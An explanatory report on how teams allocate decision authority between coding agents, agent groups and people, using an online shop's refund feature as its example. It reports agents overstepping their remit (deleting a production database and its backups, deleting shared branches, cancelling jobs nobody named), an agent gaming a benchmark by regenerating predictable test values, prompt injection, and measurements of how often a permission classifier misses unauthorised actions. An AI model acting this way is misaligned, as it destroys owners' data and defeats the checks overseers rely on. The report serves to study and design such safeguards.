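# Who decides: allocating authority between coding agents, groups of agents and people

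## What it means to give an agent, a group of agents or a person the decision

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base (the files that make up a program), edits those files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. It takes on a whole task, such as a bug report or a new feature, whereas earlier coding assistants finished a line or drafted a function while a programmer watched. During a task, the agent makes many choices, most but not all of them trivial. Decision authority is the right to put a choice into effect, rather than only propose it or advise on it. Allocating that authority means settling in advance which choices the agent may put into effect by itself and which belong to another agent, to several agents together or to a person.

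The question of who decides became pressing once agents began to submit changes in bulk. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 changes that five commercial agents had submitted to 61,453 projects on GitHub, a large public host for code, by 22 June 2025. About nine in ten came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, which had been out for barely five weeks. They found the changes by traces such as bot accounts and branch names, so the count probably misses work that left no such trace. They describe the developer's remaining role as setting goals and permissions and reviewing the finished work, which leaves open which permissions to set and which finished work a person has to review.

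### From an edit to a running shop

Suppose an online shop's software can take payments but cannot issue refunds. The owners want to add refunds, and a coding agent gets the task.

The shop's code is kept in a repository, a store of files that keeps every earlier version. The agent opens a branch, which starts as a copy of the main version, and records its edits there in steps called commits, so the version everyone relies on stays unchanged. Tests, small programs that check whether the software still works as it should, run on the branch. When the work is ready, the agent opens a pull request, a request to add the branch's changes to the main version that shows the differences line by line. A person or another agent reviews it. Merging then adds the changes to the main version, and deployment puts that version on the servers that customers use.

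A code change affects different people at different stages. While it is on a branch, it affects no one else, and deleting the branch removes it. Once it is merged, other developers have to work with it because their own work builds on it. It reaches customers when it is deployed. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, so whoever merges a change there also decides to release it.

Some actions take effect without being reviewed or merged. If an agent has the password to the live database, a deletion command it runs during ordinary work removes real records immediately. A change to a setting made directly in an administration panel also takes effect immediately. A team that controls merging but gives the agent passwords to live systems therefore controls only part of what the agent can decide.

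The refund task contains at least these five decisions:

1. Renaming an internal function. The agent wants to call it "issue refund" where it used to be "process return". Customers never see the name, and the change takes effect at the merge.
2. Choosing how to split the refund list into pages. The program can fetch entries by page number, which is simple but may skip or repeat an entry when new refunds arrive while someone is reading. Or it can continue from the last entry shown, which avoids that and makes it harder to jump to page nine.
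3. Changing the database structure. Refunds need a place in the database, either a new table or new columns in the table of orders. The change takes effect when a script alters the live database, and every program that reads those tables has to fit the new shape.
4. Setting who may authorise a refund. It could be any support employee, or only a manager above a certain sum.
5. Deleting old production data. "Production" is the live system. Payment records in an outdated format get in the way of the new structure, and the agent's work would be simpler without them. Deletion takes effect at once, and only a backup can bring the records back.

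The amount of code involved is a poor guide to the importance of these decisions. Renaming the function may change forty files, while the rule on who may pay out the shop's money may be a single line.

### Proposing, advising, approving and deciding

To decide is to make a choice take effect. To propose is to put forward a specific choice in a form that could take effect, such as a pull request, so an agent that has written every line of the refund feature has so far only proposed it. To advise is to offer a judgement that the decider can ignore, as with most review comments. Approval is a person's consent to a proposed action, given before it takes effect.

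Approving a change and deciding to make it can be separate, though one person often does both with the same click, which is perhaps why people confuse them. A manager may approve a new database structure and leave an engineer to choose when to make the change, or to drop the plan if a problem turns up. Repository settings can also give an adviser more authority. If they block every merge until a security agent's check has passed, that agent holds a veto, even if everyone still calls its output advice.

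Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, build a whole framework on this separation. They argue that producing a change confers no authority to accept it, and they have each change pass through three states. A candidate is a result ready for examination. An eligible change has passed the engineering checks, one of which is whether a legitimate owner exists for each area of risk that the change touches. An accepted change has, in addition, the formal consent of everyone whose consent the rules require. If *K* is the set of those people or roles for a change *x*, then:

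Accepted(*x*) holds exactly when Eligible(*x*) holds and Accept<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) holds for every *k* in *K*.

Say the shop has one person responsible for payments and another for data, and neither can overrule the other. The new database structure passes every check and the payments owner accepts it, but the data owner has not yet answered. The change is therefore eligible but not yet accepted. Reviews from ten more agents would add evidence but could not replace the data owner's consent. Wang and Liu similarly argue that a founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty multiplies the work without changing who has the final say.

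Permission to merge a change doesn't settle who has the authority to accept it. A repository administrator may be able to merge a change without having the standing to accept its business risk, while a compliance officer may have that standing but no deployment password. To find out who decides, Wang and Liu would look at the written rules, what the tools enforce, and what people do in practice. The tools include branch protection (settings that block a merge until stated conditions hold), a file called CODEOWNERS that lists who is responsible for which parts of the code, and deployment permissions. If these sources disagree, Wang and Liu hold that there is no valid way to accept the change until someone resolves the conflict. That rule would be burdensome if applied to every renamed function, but it seems about right for deciding who may authorise refunds.

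The framework is theoretical and, as the paper states, still needs empirical testing. It assumes that responsibility for the remaining risk always stays with an identifiable person or institution, but an agent can still have operational authority within a boundary that someone has delegated. When the shop lets its agent merge a renamed function without anyone reviewing the change, the agent makes the decision, and the person who set that rule is responsible for the result.

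### The four routes

A team with several agents has four routes, or ways of deciding. Letting a single agent decide is fast, but only the automatic tests check its work. A specialist agent has better knowledge, tools or instructions for an area such as security or databases, so it can make better decisions there, though the team has to build it, maintain it and hand decisions over to it. In a discussion among agents, one may notice what another missed. The discussion takes longer and uses several times the computing, however, and similar agents may still make the same mistakes. A person can judge what the shop actually wants and answer for the choice, but human attention is scarce and slow to arrive.

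A decision belongs to whoever makes the choice take effect. A database agent may draft a new table and three other agents may argue over it, but if nothing happens until the data owner approves and releases the change, the decision has gone to a person. The relative drawbacks of giving a decision to an agent, a group of agents or a person depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Levels, thresholds and roles

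Long before software agents wrote code, engineers asked whether a person or a machine should decide. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied underwater vehicles that a person steers remotely, without being able to control every movement of a mechanical arm directly. It introduced an influential scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, it acts unless the human stops it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The scale has one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. Later human factors researchers separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let a system have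 a different level of automation for each. Under that scheme, the refund agent could investigate the old payment records alone but have no part in deciding whether to delete them.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), turned the choice between acting and holding back into arithmetic. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in a calendar entry. Call that probability *p*. There are four possible outcomes, since the program acts or waits and the user wants the service or does not, and each has a utility *u*. The expected utilities are:

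- acting: *p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted)
- waiting: *p* · *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(wait, unwanted)

Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold above which acting is better:

*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Here *L* is the loss from acting when the user did not want the action, *u*(wait, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted), and *B* is the benefit of acting when the user did want it, *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(wait, wanted). The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50% if *L* equals *B*, or above 99% if *L* is ninety-nine times *B*.

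The third option is to ask the user. An unwanted question usually does less damage than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than just acting. Horvitz therefore gets two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. He takes into account the harm of bothering the user needlessly, and he let users set both thresholds.

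LookOut was uncertain about what its user wanted. A coding agent may know that the shop wants refunds and still be wrong about whether anyone needs the old payment records. The same arithmetic applies if *p* is the probability that the action is right, but only if the agent estimates *p* well, which is a large assumption. Even so, the arithmetic shows that the same agent, equally confident, should act in some cases and not in others, which a scale of levels hides. An agent that is 95% sure should go ahead with a new function name, where an error does about as much harm as a success does good, but should leave the records alone if a wrong deletion would do ninety-nine times as much harm as a right one would do good.

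For present-day AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), describe five levels by the role that is left to the user. On the refund task they would look roughly like this:

| Role of the user | What happens on the refund task |
|---|---|
| Operator | The developer plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Both plan and write code, and the developer can take over the agent's part at any time |
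| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and the developer steers it through feedback and preferences |
| Approver | The agent turns to the developer only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent for a consequential action |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the developer has a log and an emergency off-switch |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, and a simple one that only does calculations may run all day unsupervised. That seems correct, and it removes the common excuse that better models must receive more authority. The paper is a conceptual essay, though, and reports no trial of which level of autonomy works best for which task.

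### Why one level for the whole agent is too coarse

At the observer level, the refund agent may delete the payment records while the developer reads about it in the log. At the operator level, the developer spends the afternoon directing it through new function names. The approver level seems a sensible compromise, but how well it works depends on which actions count as consequential. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this among their open questions, since an agent may not be able to tell reliably. They do let the user specify in advance which actions need approval. That list then mostly determines what the agent can do on its own, and the name of the level adds little information.

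The US military had the same difficulty with unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them of little help to designers. One objection was that such levels wrongly imply that a vehicle can operate at one fixed level for an entire mission. The advisers wanted designers to divide the functions explicitly between human and computer, and to let the division vary with the phase of the mission. This is a committee's judgement about vehicles and is not based on an experiment, but the reasoning transfers easily to a refund feature, because that work has phases too, and reading the code is very different from altering the live database.

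A single level is easy to state and to check. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy for a given set of tools and a given environment. Such a cap can coexist with finer rules beneath it. One level may well be enough for an agent that only corrects spelling in the shop's help pages, since its decisions hardly differ in importance.

The refund agent's decisions differ greatly, so a team has to assign authority by decision rather than by agent. Nobody can write a separate rule for every choice an agent might meet, but a team can form decision classes, which are groups of decisions with similar enough consequences to be handled the same way. The allocation of authority will be only as good as the team's sorting of decisions into these classes.

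## Sorting decisions by what a mistake would cost

To sort decisions into classes, a team first lists them. Most come from the changes its agents submitted over the past few weeks, and the rest come from what the agents' passwords and permissions let them do directly. For each decision, the team asks whether anyone can undo it, how many people and systems it affects, whether a test can show it is wrong before it takes effect, and whether the agent knows what the requester wants. Decisions with similar answers form a class.

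*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes eleven characteristics of a task, including its duration and the computing it needs. Those help in planning the work, but four questions are probably enough for sorting decisions. Whether a decision can be undone and how far its effects reach largely determine how much harm a mistake would do. Whether there are tests and whether the intentions are known determine how likely a mistake is to get through.

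### Whether anyone can undo it

The shop can change a function's name back in minutes, and nobody can recreate payment records that no longer exist anywhere. Between these extremes, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, distinguish five classes of action and suggest a default policy for each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default for the agent | Possible example from the refund task |
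|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Act | Reading the refund code |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Adding an empty refunds table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing who can open the refund screen |
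| R4, irreversible | No step recalls the action or makes up for it | Never act alone | Deleting payment records that nobody has copied |

Exact restoration requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can write it back without another person's help, and that nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An undo command alone guarantees none of this. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work, in all four versions of the test file. They found the same with databases, where dropping a new table after someone had added a row to it destroyed the row, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. A decision can therefore change class simply because time passes. The shop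 can drop its refunds table harmlessly on the first morning, but a week later it would lose a week of refunds.

An agent has to prepare to undo an action before taking it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for agents that work on the same system at once, splits each tool into a part that saves what a reversal will need (for a deletion, a copy of the data), a part that acts and a part that reverses the action. Payments and emails to outsiders have no reversing part. The copy also has to be kept where the agent can't delete it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent there was reportedly working on a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it deleted the production database and the backups.

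Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these ratings and saw each action in isolation, so the figure is rough. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of agent tools labels 115 of the 203 tools that change anything irreversible, but it classes tools by their broadest effect, not by how often agents use them. If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, a team could require a person to approve every irreversible action without stopping the work very often.

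People will disagree about the labels. Sufi reviewed 148 tools in the catalogue, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft on only 75 tools and were stricter on 67. He and Waghmare do not treat this as a measure of accuracy. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery, so a team should write those assumptions next to the label.

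### How far it reaches

A bad function name annoys the developers who work on that program. A bad paging choice affects the support staff who read the refund list. A change to the database structure affects every program that uses those tables, and the rule on who may authorise refunds affects the whole support team and the shop's bank account. The old payment records may matter to people the developers never meet, such as accountants and customers in a dispute.

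A tool's name gives little indication of how much a call to it can affect. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, assigns risk to the whole call, including both the tool and the values the agent passes to it. The same command can delete only the records that match a narrow filter or delete all of them, so "database commands" would be a poor decision class.

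Coding agents do not seem to be much more cautious on their own when an action could affect shared or live systems. Ji and colleagues gave agents 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, each in 32 wordings. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether the action fell on a contained system or on a shared or live one. The agents could act without confirmation. Across five combinations of coding tool and model, they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may be more careful.

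The kind of system mattered more. When a task changed one bounded object, such as a branch or a build file, agents went beyond the necessary scope in roughly 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the area. The figure was about 60% for deployment and traffic settings and 77% for infrastructure settings, because a change to a shared mechanism also affects things the agent didn't mean to alter. Ji and colleagues therefore consider full autonomy reasonable for bounded objects but want a person involved for shared controls.

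### Whether a test can show it wrong first

If the agent renames the function and misses one place that still uses the old name, the tests will probably fail before the merge. A test can also add a refund while another program reads page two of the list, then check that no entry went missing. Running the script for the new structure on a copy of the database shows whether it works, though perhaps not how it behaves under a full day's orders. Tests help much less with the two remaining decisions. A test can show that the program lets any employee refund any sum, but not whether the company should allow that. A test of the deletion script will pass if the script removes exactly the records in the outdated format, even if the accountant needs them.

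*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Tests compare a program with the recorded requirements, under assumed conditions. The requirements may differ from what people want, and the conditions may differ from the real world. In one case, an agent was asked to speed up a key–value store, a program that keeps values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But the agent had noticed that the test values were predictable, and its version generated them afresh instead of storing them. The written requirements did not say that the program had to store the values.

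More reviewers do not necessarily help here. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who read the same incomplete requirements can miss the same omission. A discussion among agents can therefore make a mistake about the paging method less likely, because the evidence is in the code, but it may not make a mistake about the deletion any less likely.

### Whether the agent knows what the requester wants

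The owners asked for refunds but didn't say who may grant them, and they may not know yet. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a stakeholder who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. They also describe the opposite failure, in which an agent builds in a business rule it invented, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests.

Ji and colleagues measured what happens when part of an instruction is missing. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and successful. When the reference to the target was vaguest, only 8.6% were, and the agent acted on the wrong thing in 75.1% of runs. Vagueness about the intended action did less damage, lowering the rate of safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. An instruction such as "Clean up the old payment data" is therefore dangerous mainly because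 it doesn't specify which data to clean up.

*AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents under incomplete instructions, found that agents comply less when constraints are unclear and seldom ask about them. It recommends stating before the work starts which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. Nobody has tested that advice as an intervention, but following it takes little effort. One sentence from the owner, such as "managers approve refunds above $200", turns an unknown preference into a rule that an agent can implement and test.

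### Comparing the routes

Once a class has a rough loss attached to it, a team can compare the four routes with one formula:

expected cost = (chance that a wrong decision takes effect × loss) + cost of deciding

The loss includes repair and whatever damage occurs before someone notices. The cost of deciding includes computing, people's time and the delay while the work waits. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) balance similar costs to derive escalation thresholds. Here the formula serves only to choose a default route for a class. Every figure in this table is illustrative:

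| Route | Chance of error | Cost of deciding | Cheapest when the loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 5% | $0.50 | below $100 |
| Specialist agent | 4% | $1.50 | $100 to $350 |
| Discussion among agents | 3% | $5 | $350 to $3,500 |
| Person | 2% | $40 | above $3,500 |

Each boundary is the loss at which two neighbouring routes cost the same. If the cheaper route has error chance *e*₁ and deciding cost *c*₁, and the more careful one has *e*₂ and *c*₂, the boundary is

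*L*\* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

A specialist costs $1 more than a single agent and has an error rate one percentage point lower, so using the specialist saves money on average when a mistake costs more than $1 / 0.01 = $100. If a bad function name costs $20, the expected cost is $1.50 with the single agent and $40.40 with a person. For a bad database structure that costs $2,000, the expected cost is $65 with the discussion, $80 with a person and $81.50 with the specialist.

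These bands depend heavily on the assumed error chances. If the discussion's error chance is 3.8% instead of 3%, its band shrinks from $350–$3,500 to about $1,750–$1,940. At 4%, the same as the specialist's, a discussion is never worth its price, and the cheapest choice changes from the specialist directly to the person at $1,925. With the original error chances, if waiting for a person delays the feature at an extra cost of $200, the person becomes the cheapest choice only for losses above $23,500. The error chances have to come from evidence about each route, ideally from the team's own trials.

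The chance of error also differs between classes of decision. For a renamed function, good tests push it towards zero on every route, so there is little reason to pay for anything but the single agent. On the refund rule, agents that know nothing about what the owner wants might be wrong half the time, whether one of them decides or five do. If a person is still wrong 2% of the time, the person is the cheapest choice when a mistake would cost more than about $82.

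### Where the arithmetic breaks down

If the agent exposed customers' payment details, the shop could count the fines and refunds but would struggle to put a figure on customers' lost trust. A team can still rank harms that have no sensible price. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI systems, sets a system's autonomy with a written table instead of dollar amounts. The table rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the system has done on that type of task. A system with a mature record on well-defined, easily checked work gets autonomy tier 4 if errors matter little, but only tier 2 if they could do legal, financial or safety damage. Every system starts as "unproven" on each new type of task, however good it is in general.

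Expected cost is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because averaging hides the size of the loss. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $20 million loss has an expected cost of $200, which would put it among routine decisions. But the shop will either lose nothing or lose $20 million and close. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that when harm is both irreversible and beyond what an institution will tolerate, detecting the error or planning to reverse it cannot be enough. The harm has to be prevented first, either by never giving the agent the permission or by sending the action through a separate route with its own authorisation. The paper is about finance, but its conclusion also fits the old payment records well, so the refund agent should have no permission to delete production data.

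A large action can stay under any threshold if it is split into small steps. Suppose the agent deletes the old records one month at a time, and a wrong deletion of one month costs $90. Each deletion is small enough for a single agent to decide, but sixty of them put $5,400 at risk, which is enough that a person should decide. Several agents can also split an action between them, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that a group may carry out a composite action that no member could perform alone. The shop should therefore add up the possible loss over the whole task and all the agents working on it.

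Waghmare and Sufi tested a version of this with a check that tracks what an agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the check treats any later call that could send data to a destination not on an approved list as irreversible. They replayed records of earlier agent runs, some with planted attacks. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the check would have required approval every time, compared with 18 times for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All eleven extra catches depend on counting a web page fetch as a possible leak. Nobody was there to answer the approval requests, so the replay does not show how much harm the check would prevent.

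The formula doesn't work for choices between values. Letting every support employee issue refunds favours speed and trust in staff, while requiring a manager favours control. More careful thought wouldn't show either policy to be the correct one, so a "2% chance of error" means little, even when the owner decides. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks usually need a human to specify what counts as good. A person should therefore set the refund rule, even if the sums are small.

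### Writing the classes down

An agent can follow this sorting only if it is written down. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing the rules as three kinds of norms: permissions state what an agent may do, obligations what it must do, and prohibitions what it must not do. Each norm has a subject, an object, a condition and a consequence. In one of the paper's examples, the coding agent (subject) expects the testing agent (object) to check the code for privacy leaks (consequence) once a task is implemented (condition). The shop might permit its agent to rename internal functions when all tests pass, oblige it to try database scripts on a copy, and prohibit it from deleting production records.

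Under this proposal, agents check their own goals, plans and actions against the norms. Dam and colleagues have built the core of such an agent, but their paper is a vision paper and leaves experiments with norms to later work. The obvious weakness is that an agent will misjudge whether it has complied with a norm it has misread.

Davis, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, place enforcement outside the agent. They hold that a rule is only guidance until a mechanism, or a person accountable for admitting the work, enforces it. The mechanisms are constraints, sensors, validators and gates. For example, the agent may lack a permission, or a check may block a merge. Only settled obligations are enforced this way, and uncertain intentions stay open. The prohibition on deleting production data could become a gate today, but a $200 limit on refunds should wait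 until the owner has chosen it. For an existing code base, they suggest counting and clearing a rule's current violations before enforcing it.

Davis and colleagues' main evidence is DocAble, a document-accessibility system that Davis built with coding agents over about twenty weeks. Six to eight agents produced around 200 commits a day, too many for one engineer to review. The project went from no gate scripts to 102. Its checks caught six cases of a known mismatch between the code and its written models, and the mismatch did not recur across 56 later features. The drawback was that tests, models and other supporting material grew to about three times the size of the production code. The evidence comes from one project described by its own developer and six companies' accounts of their own practice, so it cannot show that the gates caused the improvement, and Davis and colleagues do not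 claim that it does.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that a classification by reversibility and impact blocks safe actions if too coarse and is hard to maintain if too fine. A small company could probably start with five or six classes and split one only when the decisions in it keep needing different treatment.

Even a good set of classes doesn't settle what an agent should do when the owner has gone home for the weekend. Krentsel and colleagues propose that when no stakeholder can resolve an open question, the agent should take only reversible actions, for example in an isolated copy of the system or inside a database transaction (a group of changes that the database can still cancel). The agent should wait for explicit approval before doing anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The refund agent could build both versions of the authorisation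 rule on its branch and test the new table on a copy, but it could not deploy either version, email customers or change the old records. On Monday, the owner could choose between two working drafts.

That seems a good default, though nobody has yet tested it against the alternatives. It depends heavily on the "reversible" label being right, and undoing an action can destroy work done since. For each action it calls reversible, the shop should record where the saved copy is, who can restore it and until when.

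## Letting one agent decide alone within set limits

The refund agent can safely rename a function by itself, but it may also be able to run a command that changes the live shop. So a team that wants to let it decide some things alone has to limit what else it can do. The usual ways to do this are fixed rules, a sandbox and a second model that judges each action.

### Rules, sandboxes and a second model

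A fixed rule treats every matching tool call or command the same way. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an allow rule lets matching actions run, an ask rule sends them to the user and a deny rule blocks them. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules that the organisation sets centrally, since these apply before any other check and users cannot override them. Fixed rules don't adapt to the task, however, so a rule that allows deletion commands also allows mistaken deletions.

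People also write rules too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules let practically any command through.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, lists one among Claude Code's safety features. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone judging the agent's intentions correctly. But the agent can still do damage inside it, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can delete the folder the agent is working in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also notes that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability and that any work requiring the network breaks the isolation.

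A second model can take the conversation into account. It can let the agent delete a branch that the user named but stop it from deleting one that it picked itself, which a fixed rule or a sandbox can't easily do. Unlike a rule or a sandbox, a second model can also misread the situation.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. Before that, Claude Code normally asked before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and some avoided them by switching off permission checks altogether. Auto mode is mainly for that second group. It sorts each action as follows:

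1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. The user's own narrow allow rules also take effect here, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reason is that version control records such edits, so people can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This covers shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere on the computer.

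The first step applies when the refund agent reads the payment code, and the second applies when it renames a function. The script that changes the database structure goes to the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. In the first, the model is told to block when in doubt and answers only yes or no. Most actions pass this stage, so the check is fast and takes little compute. If an action is flagged, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This second stage can approve harmless actions that were flagged by mistake, but harmful actions that pass the first stage never reach it.

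When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch two kinds of failure. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more to reach it than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The company's internal incident log includes an attempt to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

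### What the classifier reads

The March version of the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed everything the agent wrote about those actions so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier. For example, an agent about to delete the old payment records might write that the owner had implicitly agreed earlier. The agent may even "believe" this, but its statement isn't evidence that the owner consented.

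Anthropic also removed tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input. An attacker can plant instructions in these results to redirect an agent, which is called prompt injection. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

Leaving material out could have made the classifier worse, so Anthropic tried other combinations. The classifier did worse on a set of real cases of overreach when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the chosen version, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

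Resistance to prompt injection is harder to credit to auto mode. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the resistance probably came from the models themselves.

### Authorised, or merely useful

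In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. This served the user's goal, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

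An agent can often work out from the goal whether an action would be useful, but the action is authorised only if someone entitled to permit it has done so for that action and that target. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the shop's owner asks the agent to add refunds, the request covers writing the refund code but not deleting the old payment records.

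Anthropic's current documentation turns this into an order of precedence:

- Hard denials always block. By default, they cover sending private data outside.
- Soft denials block destructive or risky actions unless an exception or the user's explicit wish applies.
- Exceptions cancel matching soft denials.
- The user's explicit wish cancels the remaining soft denials, but only if the user directly and specifically described the action.

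An instruction to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The user has to ask for that explicitly, as in "force-push this branch". Permission covers one action unless the user makes clear that it also covers later ones.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. The shop should put any limit it depends on into a deny rule.

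### Forty false blocks and nine missed actions

The false block rate is the share of harmless actions that a check stops, and the missed harm rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Anthropic measured them on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks in 10,000 real actions | Missed harm in 52 real cases of overreach | Missed harm in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
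| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The check blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 40 in 10,000, compared with 850 for the first stage alone. Most of these blocks cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way. The actions came from Anthropic's employees, so the rate may differ at a small company.

The 17% is far less certain because it represents only nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the 95% Wilson interval). The rise from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of only five or six actions. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

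The classifier did better on data leaks, perhaps because sending secrets to an unknown address is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for. Anthropic looked at its misses on real overreach and found that in most of them the classifier had detected the danger but then treated something the user said as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push that the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

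The second stage is worth having if harmful actions cost fairly little. Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them exceed what anyone authorised. At Anthropic's error rates, the first stage alone would miss one or two of the 20 and stop about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would miss three or four and stop about 40. Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 800 false blocks but lets through about two more harmful actions. If a false block costs 50 cents, that saves $400, which is worthwhile only if the average harmful action costs less than about $200. A harmful action in ordinary development work may well cost less than that, but a command that can reach the payment records needs a stricter limit.

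### A harder test, with unclear permission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. The requests differed in how exactly they named the target, how many things they might apply to and how much was at stake. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the user had authorised and placed similar, unauthorised targets nearby. The agent worked in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

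Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the check helped only slightly on these requests.

Some of the misses occurred because the classifier did not review every action. Auto mode approves edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of all actions and 51 of the 115 misses. Reviewing an edit later is a good safeguard for source code on a branch, but a weaker one for a file that a live system reads, because the edit may take effect before anyone looks at it. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did review, so having it review more actions would not have solved the problem alone.

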